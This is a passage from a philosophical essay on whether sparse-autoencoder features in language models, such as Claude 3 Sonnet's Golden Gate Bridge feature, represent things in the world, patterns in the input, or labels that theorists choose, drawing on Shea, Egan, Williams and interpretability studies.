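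Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this approach to language models. They distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding" and argue that four of them connect representations only to other representations. The fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved. In a later Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that referential grounding requires a state to carry information about the thing it represents, even if indirectly, and to have been selected because carrying that information was useful.

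The bridge feature plausibly meets the first condition, because what people write about the bridge depends on what the bridge is like. The second condition is harder to assess. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the selection process is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to lower its prediction loss. For a single token, the loss is

$$-\log p$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937", and suppose for simplicity that the year is one token. If the model gives "1937" a probability of 0.1, its loss on that token is about 2.3. If it gives a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. One way to make this improvement is to develop a direction that is active whenever a text is about the bridge, however the text puts it, and from which later layers can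 get "1937" when the sentence calls for a year. Gradient descent then tends to strengthen both the weights that produce this direction and the weights that make use of it. On this account, training favoured the bridge feature because it improved predictions in texts about the bridge.

It is less clear whether the bridge itself helps to explain that success. A defender of the worldly label can argue that it does, because it explains why one direction is useful for so many different texts. An English engineering report and a Japanese travel blog have few tokens in common, but they agree on when the bridge opened, what colour it is and where it leads. Training favoured the direction because the texts share a pattern, and they share it because they are about the same bridge. This seems to me the best argument that selection by training can support a worldly label.

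However, the tokens also explain the success, and they are closer to the model. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same problem in dragonflies. Certain neurons in a dragonfly fire only when a small target moves across the right part of its visual field. Their activity sends the dragonfly after the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, evolution could have selected these neurons for responding to mosquitoes or, as in the case of the snake, for responding to the light that reaches the retina. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, the neurons represent mosquitoes, because content depends on what explains the success of the system that uses the signal, and a pattern of light doesn't lead to food unless it comes from a mosquito.

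Pre-training penalizes a model for mispredicting text, not for being wrong about the world. If a text gives the wrong year for the bridge's opening, a model that predicts that year gets a lower loss than one that predicts the correct year, 1937. A fact about the bridge does not affect the model's weights unless it affects some text. More generally, Williams argues that pre-training rewards probable continuations whether or not they are true, though they often are.

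The parts of a system can represent things that its goal doesn't mention, so a feature's label may still refer to something in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. Chalmers describes one such experiment with Othello, in which researchers trained simple classifiers to read the state of the board from the network's activations. When they changed the activations so that a black piece on one square became white, the model's next moves suited the altered board. Nobody had trained the model to represent the board, but representing it helped the model predict moves.

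Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this argument to text prediction only tentatively, and think it is most plausible in domains with strict rules. I think Othello is an unusually easy case, because the list of earlier moves completely determines the position on the board. A language model's input text doesn't determine the colour of the Golden Gate Bridge, and could be wrong about it.

Williams gives the example of a model that has to continue a passage in the style of someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from the real capital of a country and then change it to the mistake such a person would probably make. It would then be using a representation of the world to predict false text. Another model might reach the same answer directly from statistics about which words occur together. Both models have the same training objective, so we can't tell from the objective alone which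 kind of model Sonnet is.

### Tasks and fine-tuning

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has a theory of content that draws on both a system's history and how it works now. In this theory, a state gets its content from its relation to something else, such as a correlation or a similarity of structure. The system must exploit this relation to carry out a task, and the relation must help explain why the system succeeds. An outcome counts as a task only if some process has stabilised the system's tendency to produce it. Williams lists three such processes: natural selection, contributing to the survival of an individual organism, and learning from feedback.

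On Shea's account, a system can get its tasks from learning, so language models can have tasks without having evolved. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains how Shea treats Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a human being that a lightning strike creates by accident. Swampman's inner states have no settled content at first because he has no history, but they can acquire it as he learns from his surroundings.

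What a model's states can represent then depends partly on which task its training stabilised. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears the news for a while, so people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw". That answer is now a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to produce the most probable next token. Pre-training alone supports the second description of the task.

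Fine-tuning, a later stage of training, can support the first. In a common form, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores become the reward for further training. When raters prefer true answers, the model learns to give an answer partly because it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as the most straightforward way for a language model to meet their second condition. But raters can reward only what they believe to be true, which limits how closely fine-tuning ties the model to the world. If every rater believed that Warsaw was still the capital, fine-tuning would reward "Warsaw" too.

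Templeton and colleagues studied the fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet. If its fine-tuning rewarded accuracy, the model could have had the task of giving true answers. But that would be a fact about the whole model, and Shea's theory also requires that the bridge feature help with this task because of its relation to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues mention that their method also works on the model before fine-tuning, so the bridge feature may already have existed then. If it did, pre-training would have created it for predicting tokens.

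A feature that began this way could still acquire a new function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of penguin flippers, which descend from limbs selected for flight but no longer have that function. On some theories, recent selection determines what a trait is for. Fine-tuning could likewise have preserved the bridge feature because the feature helped the model give true answers about the bridge. To show this, researchers would need evidence that fine-tuning acted to keep the feature. They could, for example, damage the feature before fine-tuning and see whether fine-tuning restores it. The study of Sonnet contains no such experiment, and clamping the feature in a finished model can't provide this evidence.

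CLIP raises the same problem with pictures. A photograph of Donald Trump and a caption naming him usually go together because both are about Trump, which helps explain why a neuron that responds to him is useful for matching images with captions. But CLIP's training rewards the match whether or not the caption is correct. If someone posts a photograph of an impersonator with Trump's name under it, training rewards CLIP for matching the two. Processing pixels doesn't solve the problem either. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels.

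They illustrate this with an imaginary implant called a sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds would connect the word "bridge" with the look of bridges, the sound of traffic and the movements involved in walking across one. Yet like a language model, it would still be learning only from data that people had generated. Its data would contain far more information about the world than a language model's, but this is a difference of degree.

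By contrast, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models whose training connects what the robot perceives with what it does and whether its actions succeed. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot change its surroundings in the intended way. A robot fails at its task if it reaches for a cup that isn't there, just as a dragonfly fails if it chases a mere pattern of light. Neither predicting text, as Sonnet does, nor matching captions to images, as CLIP does, involves this kind of failure.

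### The places near the bridge

Another argument for labelling features by things in the world appeals to how the features are arranged. According to structural theories of content, a set of internal states represents a set of things partly because relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Williams's main example is "place cells", brain cells in rats that are each active when the animal is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the connections between the cells form something like a map. In several models of route planning, the rat uses this map to find the shortest way to a goal before it moves.

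Sonnet's features are arranged partly like the places on a map. Alcatraz is closer to the bridge than Yosemite is, and the same is true of their features. Studies of other language models have comparable findings. Williams cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, which found that similarities among models' activations for colour words modestly but significantly matched similarities among the colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that GPT-3, after seeing examples of colour names with their numerical codes, could give good codes for related colours that were not among the examples.

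The bridge feature's neighbours also include features for Governor Newsom and the film *Vertigo*, so the arrangement doesn't reflect distance on a map alone. A defender could answer that political and cultural connections are part of the world too. Coelho Mollo and Millière even allow that a model might divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts. But as with the 1906 earthquake, a simpler explanation is that the features are close together because the words are.

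Williams considers two rival explanations for a correspondence that might be taken for representation: coincidence and word statistics. A pattern in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would tell us nothing about the frog. Word statistics are harder to dismiss because texts partly mirror the world, so a model that copied only the structure of texts would still have features arranged somewhat like places. Williams therefore argues that a correspondence can give a model content about the world only if the model's processing is sensitive to the internal relations and its success depends on how well those relations match the world.

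To see why the first demand matters, suppose that a person's neurons differ slightly in colour, and that these differences happen to match something in the person's surroundings. The colours would still represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Mallory, in another post for the Brains Blog, similarly holds that closeness between two vectors in a language model represents a relation between two things only if some operation in the model uses that closeness. Mallory thinks that attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, perform such operations.

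The clamping experiments don't establish this for the bridge feature's neighbourhood, because they change how active one feature is while leaving the distances between features as they were. There is some reason to expect the distances to matter, though. Suppose the bridge and Alcatraz directions each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.5. Any later part of the model that measures activity along the bridge direction will then also pick up half of any activity along the Alcatraz direction. It is unknown whether this overlap helps the model answer questions about San Francisco or is just interference.

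The evidence is better for other relations. Williams describes work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" In certain layers, the model added a vector that changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to produce their capitals, such as Beijing for China and Mogadishu for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the results suggest that models use some relations between vectors and don't merely contain them.

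It is harder to test whether success depends on matching the world. The closest experiment Williams found is a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, who identified directions corresponding to latitude and longitude in two small language models. Pushing a city's activations away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming the country it was in. Pushing them closer helped slightly. This looks like good evidence that the directions represent things in the world, but Williams has two reservations. First, these models were trained only to predict text, so the researchers should have measured success by how probable the answers were, not by whether they were true. Second, the study tested only the activations' correspondence with geography and did not compare it with their correspondence with word statistics.

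Landau and Keren raise a related objection to the broader argument known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Its proponents observed that large models arrange their activations in increasingly similar ways, even when some are trained on images and others on text, and suggested that these arrangements are all coming to match the structure of one reality. Landau and Keren reply that similarity between models doesn't establish what either model represents. The similarity may also be weaker than it first appeared. They cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who corrected for the larger number of chance matches in larger models and found that many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some at a more local level remained.

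Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world through structural correspondence, but that nobody has yet shown that they do. The essay proposes altering a model's activations to match either the real-world relations or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. The test requires cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" may well occur with "Sydney" more often than with its capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with Abuja. For the bridge, researchers could use nearby places that people seldom mention with it and distant places that often appear in the same texts. If Sonnet answered questions about San Francisco better when its features matched the map than when they matched the texts, that would support the worldly label in a way the existing experiments don't.

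## The view that such features represent patterns in the input

Sonnet has never received anything from the Golden Gate Bridge except tokens and pixels. An input-level label goes no further than these.

### The argument from access

The simplest argument for this view starts from what a language model has access to. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, describe a language model's only "sensory" input as a sequence of integers, each of which stands for a token. For a model that handles only text, the argument is:

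1. The model receives only tokens and produces only tokens.
2. Training changes its weights only according to how well it predicts tokens.
3. So if the same texts had come from a different world, training would have produced the same features.
4. So facts about tokens explain everything the features do, and a label doesn't need to mention the bridge.

A thought experiment supports step 3. If the bridge had never existed and forgers had written every text about it, training on those texts from the same starting weights would produce the same bridge feature, and clamping it would make the model describe the same fog and toll. Fine-tuning makes no difference, because human raters affect the weights only through the scores they give to text. For Sonnet, the argument only has to count pixels as inputs along with tokens.

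Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, but step 4 doesn't follow from them. If content depends partly on the environment, as in Chalmers's example of the word "water", two identical models in different worlds could represent different things. A brain also receives only nerve signals, so the same reasoning would imply that people never represent bridges either. A defender can answer that people act on the world and learn from the results, whereas a model that predicts text doesn't. But that answer relies on how the system learns, so lack of access to the world is no longer enough by itself to establish step 4.

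The argument is more persuasive as a point about simplicity. If a label that refers to tokens predicts a feature's behaviour as well as one that refers to a thing in the world, the token label requires fewer assumptions. Experiments can test whether it predicts as well.

### Features as parts of a word's role

Grindrod describes an account of meaning that fits the input-level view. Language models depend on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. For example, "ferry" and "bus" both appear near "passengers" and "timetable". Word2vec, a small language model from 2013, learned from such patterns to place words with similar meanings close together in a space. Grindrod points out that, in a sense, pre-training directly gives a model only information about how words are distributed. This suggests holism, the view that expressions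 mean what they do because of their relations to other expressions. Many philosophers instead explain the meaning of "bridge" partly through the objects the word applies to.

Sparse autoencoders seemed to challenge this holistic view, but Grindrod argues that the features researchers find don't look like basic parts of meaning. If a model built the meaning of "king" by adding together features for *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, meanings would have such parts, and a word's place among other words would matter less.

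In the *Moby Dick* sentence with "growing", four features are noticeably active on that word. The strongest responds to forms of "grow", and the others to words ending in "-ing", words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and verbs that go with parts of the body, as in "his knees flexed". Together they describe the part that "growing" plays in the sentence, but they don't break the idea of growth into simpler ideas. Grindrod concludes that features belong to the same network as words and have the same status, and that each item's place in it depends on its closeness to the others. On this reading, the bridge feature would get its meaning from its closeness to features and words for things such as Alcatraz and San Francisco.

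Grindrod chose "growing" because it was an unusually clean case, and the features come from a model with a single layer. He also asks what picture of meaning language models suggest, without insisting that the picture is correct. To conclude that the features represent patterns in the input, one has to add that a feature's content consists entirely of its relations to words. Someone who thinks that the arrangement of features represents a map of San Francisco could accept everything Grindrod says about the arrangement and still reject that claim.

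### Reasoning features and the word "wait"

The view that features represent patterns in the input gains more support if features with impressive labels turn out to respond to simple triggers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on features that other researchers would have labelled as representing reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing texts in which a model reasons step by step with ordinary texts, and picking the features that are much more active on the reasoning. But step-by-step reasoning also contains many words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that responds only to "wait" would easily pass this comparison.

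Ma and colleagues tested several combinations of model, layer and collection of reasoning texts. For each combination, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from general web text. They then found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text without reasoning. They put three tokens at the start, spread them through the text or substituted them for random words. They also tried inserting short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually came before them.

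The researchers measured the effect as the change in average activation divided by the standard deviation. A change of at least 0.8 counted as large, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and 0.2 to 0.5 as small. In each of the 14 main settings, 45 to 90 of the 100 features showed at least a small effect, and 23 to 66 showed a large one. The researchers classified each feature by whichever way of inserting tokens worked best, which made finding an effect more likely. The effects were much weaker in two older Gemma models, where only 1 to 6 features per setting showed a large one.

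Features that passed this test faced a second one. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examined what activated each feature and guessed what it was detecting. The model then wrote texts that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning texts to keep their logic but remove the suspected trigger. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted against the feature if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The procedure allowed up to ten rounds.

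None of the 248 features tested in this way in the main settings qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the phrasing of textbook problems, such as "We are given". A label like "reasoning" would still have fitted the excerpts that activated them most strongly.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the activations for a piece of reasoning contain a cue, such as "wait", of strength $a$ along one direction. The rest of the reasoning varies from text to text and has a typical size of $b$, spread evenly over $n$ other directions, so each of them gets about $b/\sqrt{n}$. In their idealised autoencoder, a sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$ shrinks a component of size $x$ to

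$$\max(x - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

If $a = b = 1$, $n = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The other components are typically about 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.3, so nearly all of them become zero. By the bound the researchers prove, less than 0.3% of the squared size of the varied part survives on average. An autoencoder could therefore keep the cue and lose the reasoning even if the model's activations contained both.

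They don't conclude from this result that language models lack representations of reasoning, or that autoencoders can never find them. A feature might respond partly to a cue and partly to the reasoning, or the model might spread its representation of reasoning over many features. Their standard was also demanding, because a thorough search will find counterexamples to any feature that makes mistakes.

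The bridge feature passed a rough version of the paraphrase test by staying active on Wikipedia sentences in six languages. Reasoning is also a harder case than a bridge because writers don't repeat a name for it whenever it occurs. The study does show that a convincing label and good separation between two kinds of text are weak evidence against a surface trigger.

### How common are surface features?

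Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tried to count the features that no surface rule can explain. They drew 1,000 features at random from an autoencoder for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open Chinese model. For each feature, another language model judged ten passages that strongly activated it, each from a different document. A feature passed if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no single surface rule could fully explain the pattern.

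Only 172 of the 1,000 features passed. The other 828 do not necessarily all follow surface rules, because features with no recognisable pattern also failed. The judge was also instructed to count named entities as surface rules, along with exact words, fixed phrases and punctuation. It could therefore have failed the bridge feature if most of the ten passages contained the bridge's name, even if the feature also responded to descriptions and photographs.

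The number also depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. Wang and colleagues trained another one on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, and 348 of its 1,000 sampled features passed. They then tested whether features could detect backtracking, or revising a plan, in passages rewritten without the usual cue words. One of their examples is "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". The feature from the passage-level autoencoder detected 66% of such passages, while those from two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%. The test was especially hard for the token-level features because the passages left out words they had responded to. Still, both kinds of autoencoder used activations from the same layer of the same model, so some of the surface features seem to reflect the method for finding features more than the model itself.

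The narrowest features respond to a single word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a single-token feature as one dominated by a single vocabulary item and its variants. In the paper's main test, the strongest activation must exceed the second strongest by at least 30% of its own value, and at least 60% of the top 20 activating tokens must be the same word. In GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, only 364 of about 295,000 features (roughly 0.12%) met these criteria, and 91% of those were in the first layer. Such features were even rarer in the larger Gemma models.

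These features do affect predictions. Cho and colleagues removed single-token features and measured the model's score for the corresponding token before scores were converted into probabilities. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer and one autoencoder, this lowered the score significantly more than removing other features of similar strength. For this experiment they chose features whose directions resembled the model's own vector for a token, so some effect on that token was unsurprising. But most of the effect remained when they compared the features with others that resembled a token's vector to a similar degree.

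The effect also varied between families of autoencoders. With one family, for 96 to 98% of the features, the token kept roughly its old rank among the predictions read off at the same layer, apparently because other features made up for the loss. For single-token features, a label such as "the word 'river'" describes both what activates the feature and what it makes more likely, and mentioning an actual river would add nothing to that description.

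A neuron can also group unrelated subjects because their names are spelled alike. Goh and colleagues call some of CLIP's neurons "conjoined", and one of them covers Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. These have little in common apart from their first four letters, so "Philadelphia" would be a misleading label even if photographs of the city activated the neuron. A label that names a pattern of pixels would not explain the grouping either, because a photograph of a street in Philadelphia need not contain the city's name. If the neuron responds to such a photograph, the link with the Philippines probably came from the captions in CLIP's training data. The best label might therefore be a group of similar names.

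### Counting the characters in a line

Some features represent a property of the text itself, and it would be a mistake to label them as representing something in the world. A clear example comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, predicts where lines break. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so to predict their line breaks, a model has to track how much room is left on the line.

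The researchers took ordinary prose and replaced its line breaks with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku had usually inferred the width by the third line of a text. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten with its space and full stop. Adding it would bring the line to 52 characters, so Haiku correctly starts a new line.

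Several groups of features carry out this calculation. Ten features track the number of characters in the current line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Other features track the width of earlier lines, and the model combines the two to estimate how many characters remain. Later features are active only when the next word won't fit, and they make a line break more likely.

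Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the activations that encodes the character count with its average value for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line. When they removed this part, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. This causal evidence is more precise than the example conversations with the clamped bridge feature, and it supports a label such as "about 45 characters into the line". So a feature can pass demanding causal tests without representing anything outside the text.

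The same result is a problem for the argument from access, because Haiku doesn't receive characters. It receives an integer for each token, and the integer for "aluminum" doesn't indicate that the word has eight letters. The model had to learn the lengths of tokens from their effects on the text, including where lines end. If a feature could represent only what the model receives directly, even "characters in the line" would be the wrong label. Going from tokens to their lengths is a much smaller step than going from tokens to a bridge, because a token's length is fixed and no colour or location is involved. But a defender of input-level labels who accepts the smaller step can't reject a larger one just because the model lacks direct access.

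### The word "alone" and the wish to be alone

Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the word "alone" and another that responds when someone needs or wants to be alone, including in phrases without that word, such as "she would probably want some time to herself". Templeton and colleagues found both features active when they gave the model a sentence in which John says that he wants to be alone right now, followed by "John feels", and looked at which features made it continue with "sad" rather than "happy".

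The researchers measured each feature's influence by setting the feature to zero and checking how the model's preference for "sad" changed. The feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness had the most influence. The feature for the word "alone" was among the most active on the sentence but had less influence on the answer. Both "alone" features come from the same autoencoder, so a difference in method can't explain why their influence differed.

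Knowing which word is present also isn't enough to predict the activity of two of Sonnet's features for computer code. The feature for errors in code is active when a programmer misspells a variable as "rihgt", but not when the same misspelling occurs in directions written in English. It is also active when code divides by zero, which involves no misspelling. The feature for addition is active on the function name "bar" when the code defines "bar" as adding two numbers, but not when it defines "bar" as multiplying them.

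This gives critics of the input-level view a good reply. If some features follow a word and others follow a meaning that people express in various words, the distinction is real, and only the first kind should be labeled with a word. The studies that support the input-level view also rely on this distinction. Wang and colleagues could count 172 features as passing only because their test allowed a feature to be more than a surface pattern.

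The reply shows that not every feature is a detector of particular words or phrases. A defender of the input-level view can still say that the feature for wanting to be alone represents a very long list of token patterns, but that label lacks the simplicity that made the view attractive. A mention-level label, such as "passages in which someone wants to be alone", is better. It covers the different wordings and explains why the word "alone" is neither necessary nor sufficient to activate the feature, without implying that the feature represents the wish itself.

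A mention-level label fits the bridge feature equally well, because every sentence in the six-language test was a passage about the bridge.

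## The deflationary view that the theorist chooses the label

If two labels fit a feature equally well, there may be no further fact that makes one of them right. Frances Egan defends a view of this kind about the brain in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), which she summarizes in a precis on the Brains Blog. She claims that an internal state can count as a representation of a thing without standing in any special relation to it. She also claims that a state's content is not essential to it, so the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

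The view also covers artificial networks. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan writes that a theory of a neural network posits representations if it identifies patterns of activation that affect what the network does and assigns contents to them.

### Vehicles, mathematics and the gloss

Egan describes an adding machine with two mappings. The first groups the machine's physical states by their causal role, for example by treating every voltage above a certain level as the same symbol. The second assigns numbers to the symbols. The machine adds if entering the states for 2 and 3 causes it to enter the state for 5. The symbols are the vehicles, and Egan considers them as real as genes. Biologists also identify genes by what they do, ignoring some of their chemistry.

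Egan calls the numbers mathematical content, meaning the inputs and outputs of the function that a system computes. She contrasts this with cognitive content, which concerns the ability a theorist wants to explain. Examples of cognitive content are edges for vision and the position of the hand for reaching.

Her main example is an early stage of vision in the theory that David Marr published in 1982. It takes in the light intensity at each point of the image on the retina and computes

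$$\nabla^2 (G * I)$$

Here $I$ is the image, and $G * I$ is the image blurred with weights that follow a bell curve. The Laplacian, $\nabla^2$, measures how quickly the slope of the brightness changes. For a single row of points, one can approximate it at each point by adding the values of the two neighbours and subtracting twice the point's own value. If the blurred intensities are 10, 10, 10, 30, 50, 50 and 50, the results for the five inner points are 0, 20, 0, −20 and 0. The sign changes in the middle of the step from dark to light, and Marr's theory uses such sign changes to find edges.

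Egan (2013) argues in *How to think about mental content* that this formula identifies the device. The device would compute the same function inside an auditory system, or in a world where light behaved differently, although it might not find edges there. It helps us see because sharp changes in intensity in our world usually occur where an object ends or where depth, surface or lighting changes.

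In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, Egan (2018) includes such facts about the environment in what she calls the "theory proper", along with the mathematical function, the algorithm, the structures it works on and the processes that operate on them. She thinks these are enough to explain how an animal sees. She treats the statement that a cell "represents an edge" as a gloss, a convenient informal description that connects the theory with the ability it explains.

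Mathematical content doesn't require the brain to stand in some deep relation to numbers. Orlandi (2026), reviewing Egan's book in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, explains that Egan compares this content to measurement. An object can have a mass of seven grams without any meaningful relationship to the number seven.

### How a theorist chooses the gloss

A frog flicks its tongue at small dark moving things, most of which are flies. Philosophers disagree about whether the state behind this reflex represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks the choice of label depends on what the theorist wants to explain. "Fly" suits an explanation of the frog's place in its environment, "food" an explanation of how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" an explanation of how the prey-catching mechanism works.

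Egan treats the distality problem in the same way. Theorists usually say that a state represents a cat rather than a cat-shaped pattern on the retina, because they want to explain how an animal copes with its surroundings. But she notes that if a state has too many different distal causes, theorists may choose a proximal content instead, to help them keep track of what the system is doing.

She illustrates the role of convenience with a story about a textbook. On Earth, a visual device responds to edges. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, a physically identical device responds to shadows, which also helps animals there see. To sell one textbook on both planets, the author writes that the device represents "edgedows", a category covering edges and shadows. The new label is correct on both planets, but sales on Earth fall because readers there need an appendix to learn how the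 device helps animals see on Earth.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, also connects the meaning of "representation" with researchers' goals. If carrying information is enough to count as representing, a cell that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one can represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a piece of texture, all at once. Researchers who want to link the cell to a particular task need a stricter notion. Baker and colleagues consider the stricter notions better suited to some kinds of research, but not more correct.

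### The case against Shea

Many philosophers hope to find a natural relation, such as a correlation or an evolutionary function, that gives each state one definite content regardless of anyone's purposes. Egan thinks their theories reach a definite content only by tacitly relying on such purposes. Her most detailed example is Shea's theory that a state gets its content from a relation that helps explain the system's success at a task. In *Content is pragmatic* (2020), Egan accepts much of this theory but objects to one step.

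The frog's state correlates with flies, with small dark things and with nutritious flying objects. To choose between these, Shea asks which correlation plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how evolution preserved the reflex. Explaining this by the correlation with small dark things requires the extra fact that such things are usually nutritious. Explaining it by the correlation with nutritious flying objects doesn't, so Shea concludes that the state represents nutritious flying objects.

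Egan replies that all three correlations are equally objective and that the frog exploits them all. The explanation in terms of nutrition is simpler only because the theorist has already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. Simple explanations are worth having, but theorists' preference for them is not a fact about the frog.

In his replies to reviews of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea answers that content depends on causes, not on which explanation is easiest to follow. The frog survived because there was a fly where its tongue landed, not because the fly was black. Similarly, an object tips the scales because of its mass, even though its volume often goes with its mass.

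This answer works well for the frog but is less helpful for the bridge feature. Blackness merely accompanies the thing that feeds the frog, whereas the bridge led people to write the passages about it, which then shaped Sonnet's weights. If an unmediated cause is one that acts directly, only the passages qualify, because pre-training compares predictions with text. If it only has to be a real cause and not something that accompanies one, the bridge qualifies too. Someone has to choose between these readings, and Egan says such theories conceal this kind of choice.

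Egan also denies that Shea needs content to describe how organisms relate to the world. Shea points out that many different inputs can lead to one internal state, and that a list of those inputs would leave out the more distant thing they have in common. Egan agrees, but thinks a theorist can describe the pattern by naming the internal state and what it correlates with, and that adding that the state represents that thing is only a convenience. Shea responds that correlations alone don't explain why some outcomes count as successes and others don't.

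### Three glosses for the bridge feature

For the bridge feature, the vehicle is a direction in Sonnet's activations. Its mathematical description consists of the encoder formula, which gives the feature's activity for any list of activations, and an account of how later layers respond to activity along that direction.

The theory proper would also include facts about Sonnet's environment. People photograph a bridge in San Francisco and write about it in many languages, and much of what they write is true. Unlike the facts about light in Marr's theory, these facts include what people's texts are about. The theory therefore takes human meaning for granted, without assuming that anything in Sonnet has meaning.

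Each of the three candidate labels suits a different purpose. Suppose Sonnet tells a visitor to San Francisco to take the Golden Gate Bridge to Marin, and someone wants to know how it reached this answer. The label "the Golden Gate Bridge" connects the model's processing with the route the visitor will drive.

An auditor searching the training text for documents about the bridge needs to know which passages activate the feature. "Mentions of the bridge" is a better label for this purpose, because a passage with the wrong opening date is as relevant as one with the correct date.

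An engineer might change the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and find that the feature no longer responds to the bridge's Japanese name. The bridge and the passages that mention it haven't changed, so labels that refer to them don't help. The engineer needs a list of the token sequences that used to activate the feature.

If Egan is right, all three people can accept the same theory of the feature, and none of them has to be mistaken about what it represents. But her reason for usually preferring distal content applies only partly to Sonnet. An animal's success depends on how it copes with the things around it, while Sonnet's sometimes depends on the world, as when it gives directions, and sometimes mainly on text, as when it corrects someone's spelling.

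Neither experiment counts against this view. The responses to photographs and to six languages show what activates the feature, and the steering results show its effects. Both findings belong to the theory proper, and people who prefer different labels can accept them.

Egan makes a similar point about place cells in rats' brains. The philosopher William Bechtel argues that neuroscientists study these cells to find out what they represent. Egan replies that the real achievement was finding out what makes a cell fire and how its firing guides the rat. Once researchers know this, she argues, saying that the cell represents a location adds nothing of theoretical importance.

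Her view differs from fictionalism, which holds that representations are useful fictions. Fictional objects can't cause anything, but changing the bridge feature changes what Sonnet writes, and would do so even if nobody had labelled the feature.

The view doesn't make every label acceptable, either. Egan gives the example of interpreting a system's states as stock prices, which would be justified only if the states tracked the market. Similarly, "the Eiffel Tower" would be a bad label for the bridge feature, because we couldn't use it to predict what activates the feature most strongly or what clamping it does. It's hard to think of a purpose for labeling Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-counting features as something outside the text. A feature's causes and effects rule out most labels, and the theorist's purposes matter only for choosing among the rest.

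### Can the vehicles be real if the content is a gloss?

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that Egan can combine realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content. Neuroscientists have to work out what the vehicles are, because the brain doesn't come divided into them. They look for activity that correlates with something such as a cue, provisionally treat the activity as representing the cue, and then revise their view of both the vehicle and what it represents. They may decide, for example, that the vehicle is the timing of a cell's signals rather than their rate, or a population of cells rather than just one. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is part of the theory, since researchers need it to identify the vehicles. They suspect that Egan will have to become either a pragmatist or a realist about both vehicles and content.

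Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that a cue is not itself a content. The correlation between the cell and the cue is an objective fact that belongs to the theory and helps determine the content, but the theorist's goals also help determine it. Researchers can use a label as a placeholder and revise it once they understand the mechanism. She adds that a good theory should also hold in environments where the original gloss would make no sense.

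Interpretability research partly supports Egan, because a sparse autoencoder finds its features before anyone labels them. But it also supports Mace and Roskies, because Sonnet's single San Francisco feature became several in larger autoencoders, so what counts as one vehicle depends on the autoencoder size a researcher chooses. Haider and colleagues even use content to divide up the vehicle when they split one neuron's activation into ranges. The effects of clamping a given direction are objective however researchers found it, but it is less clear whether that direction is the right unit for a theory of Sonnet.

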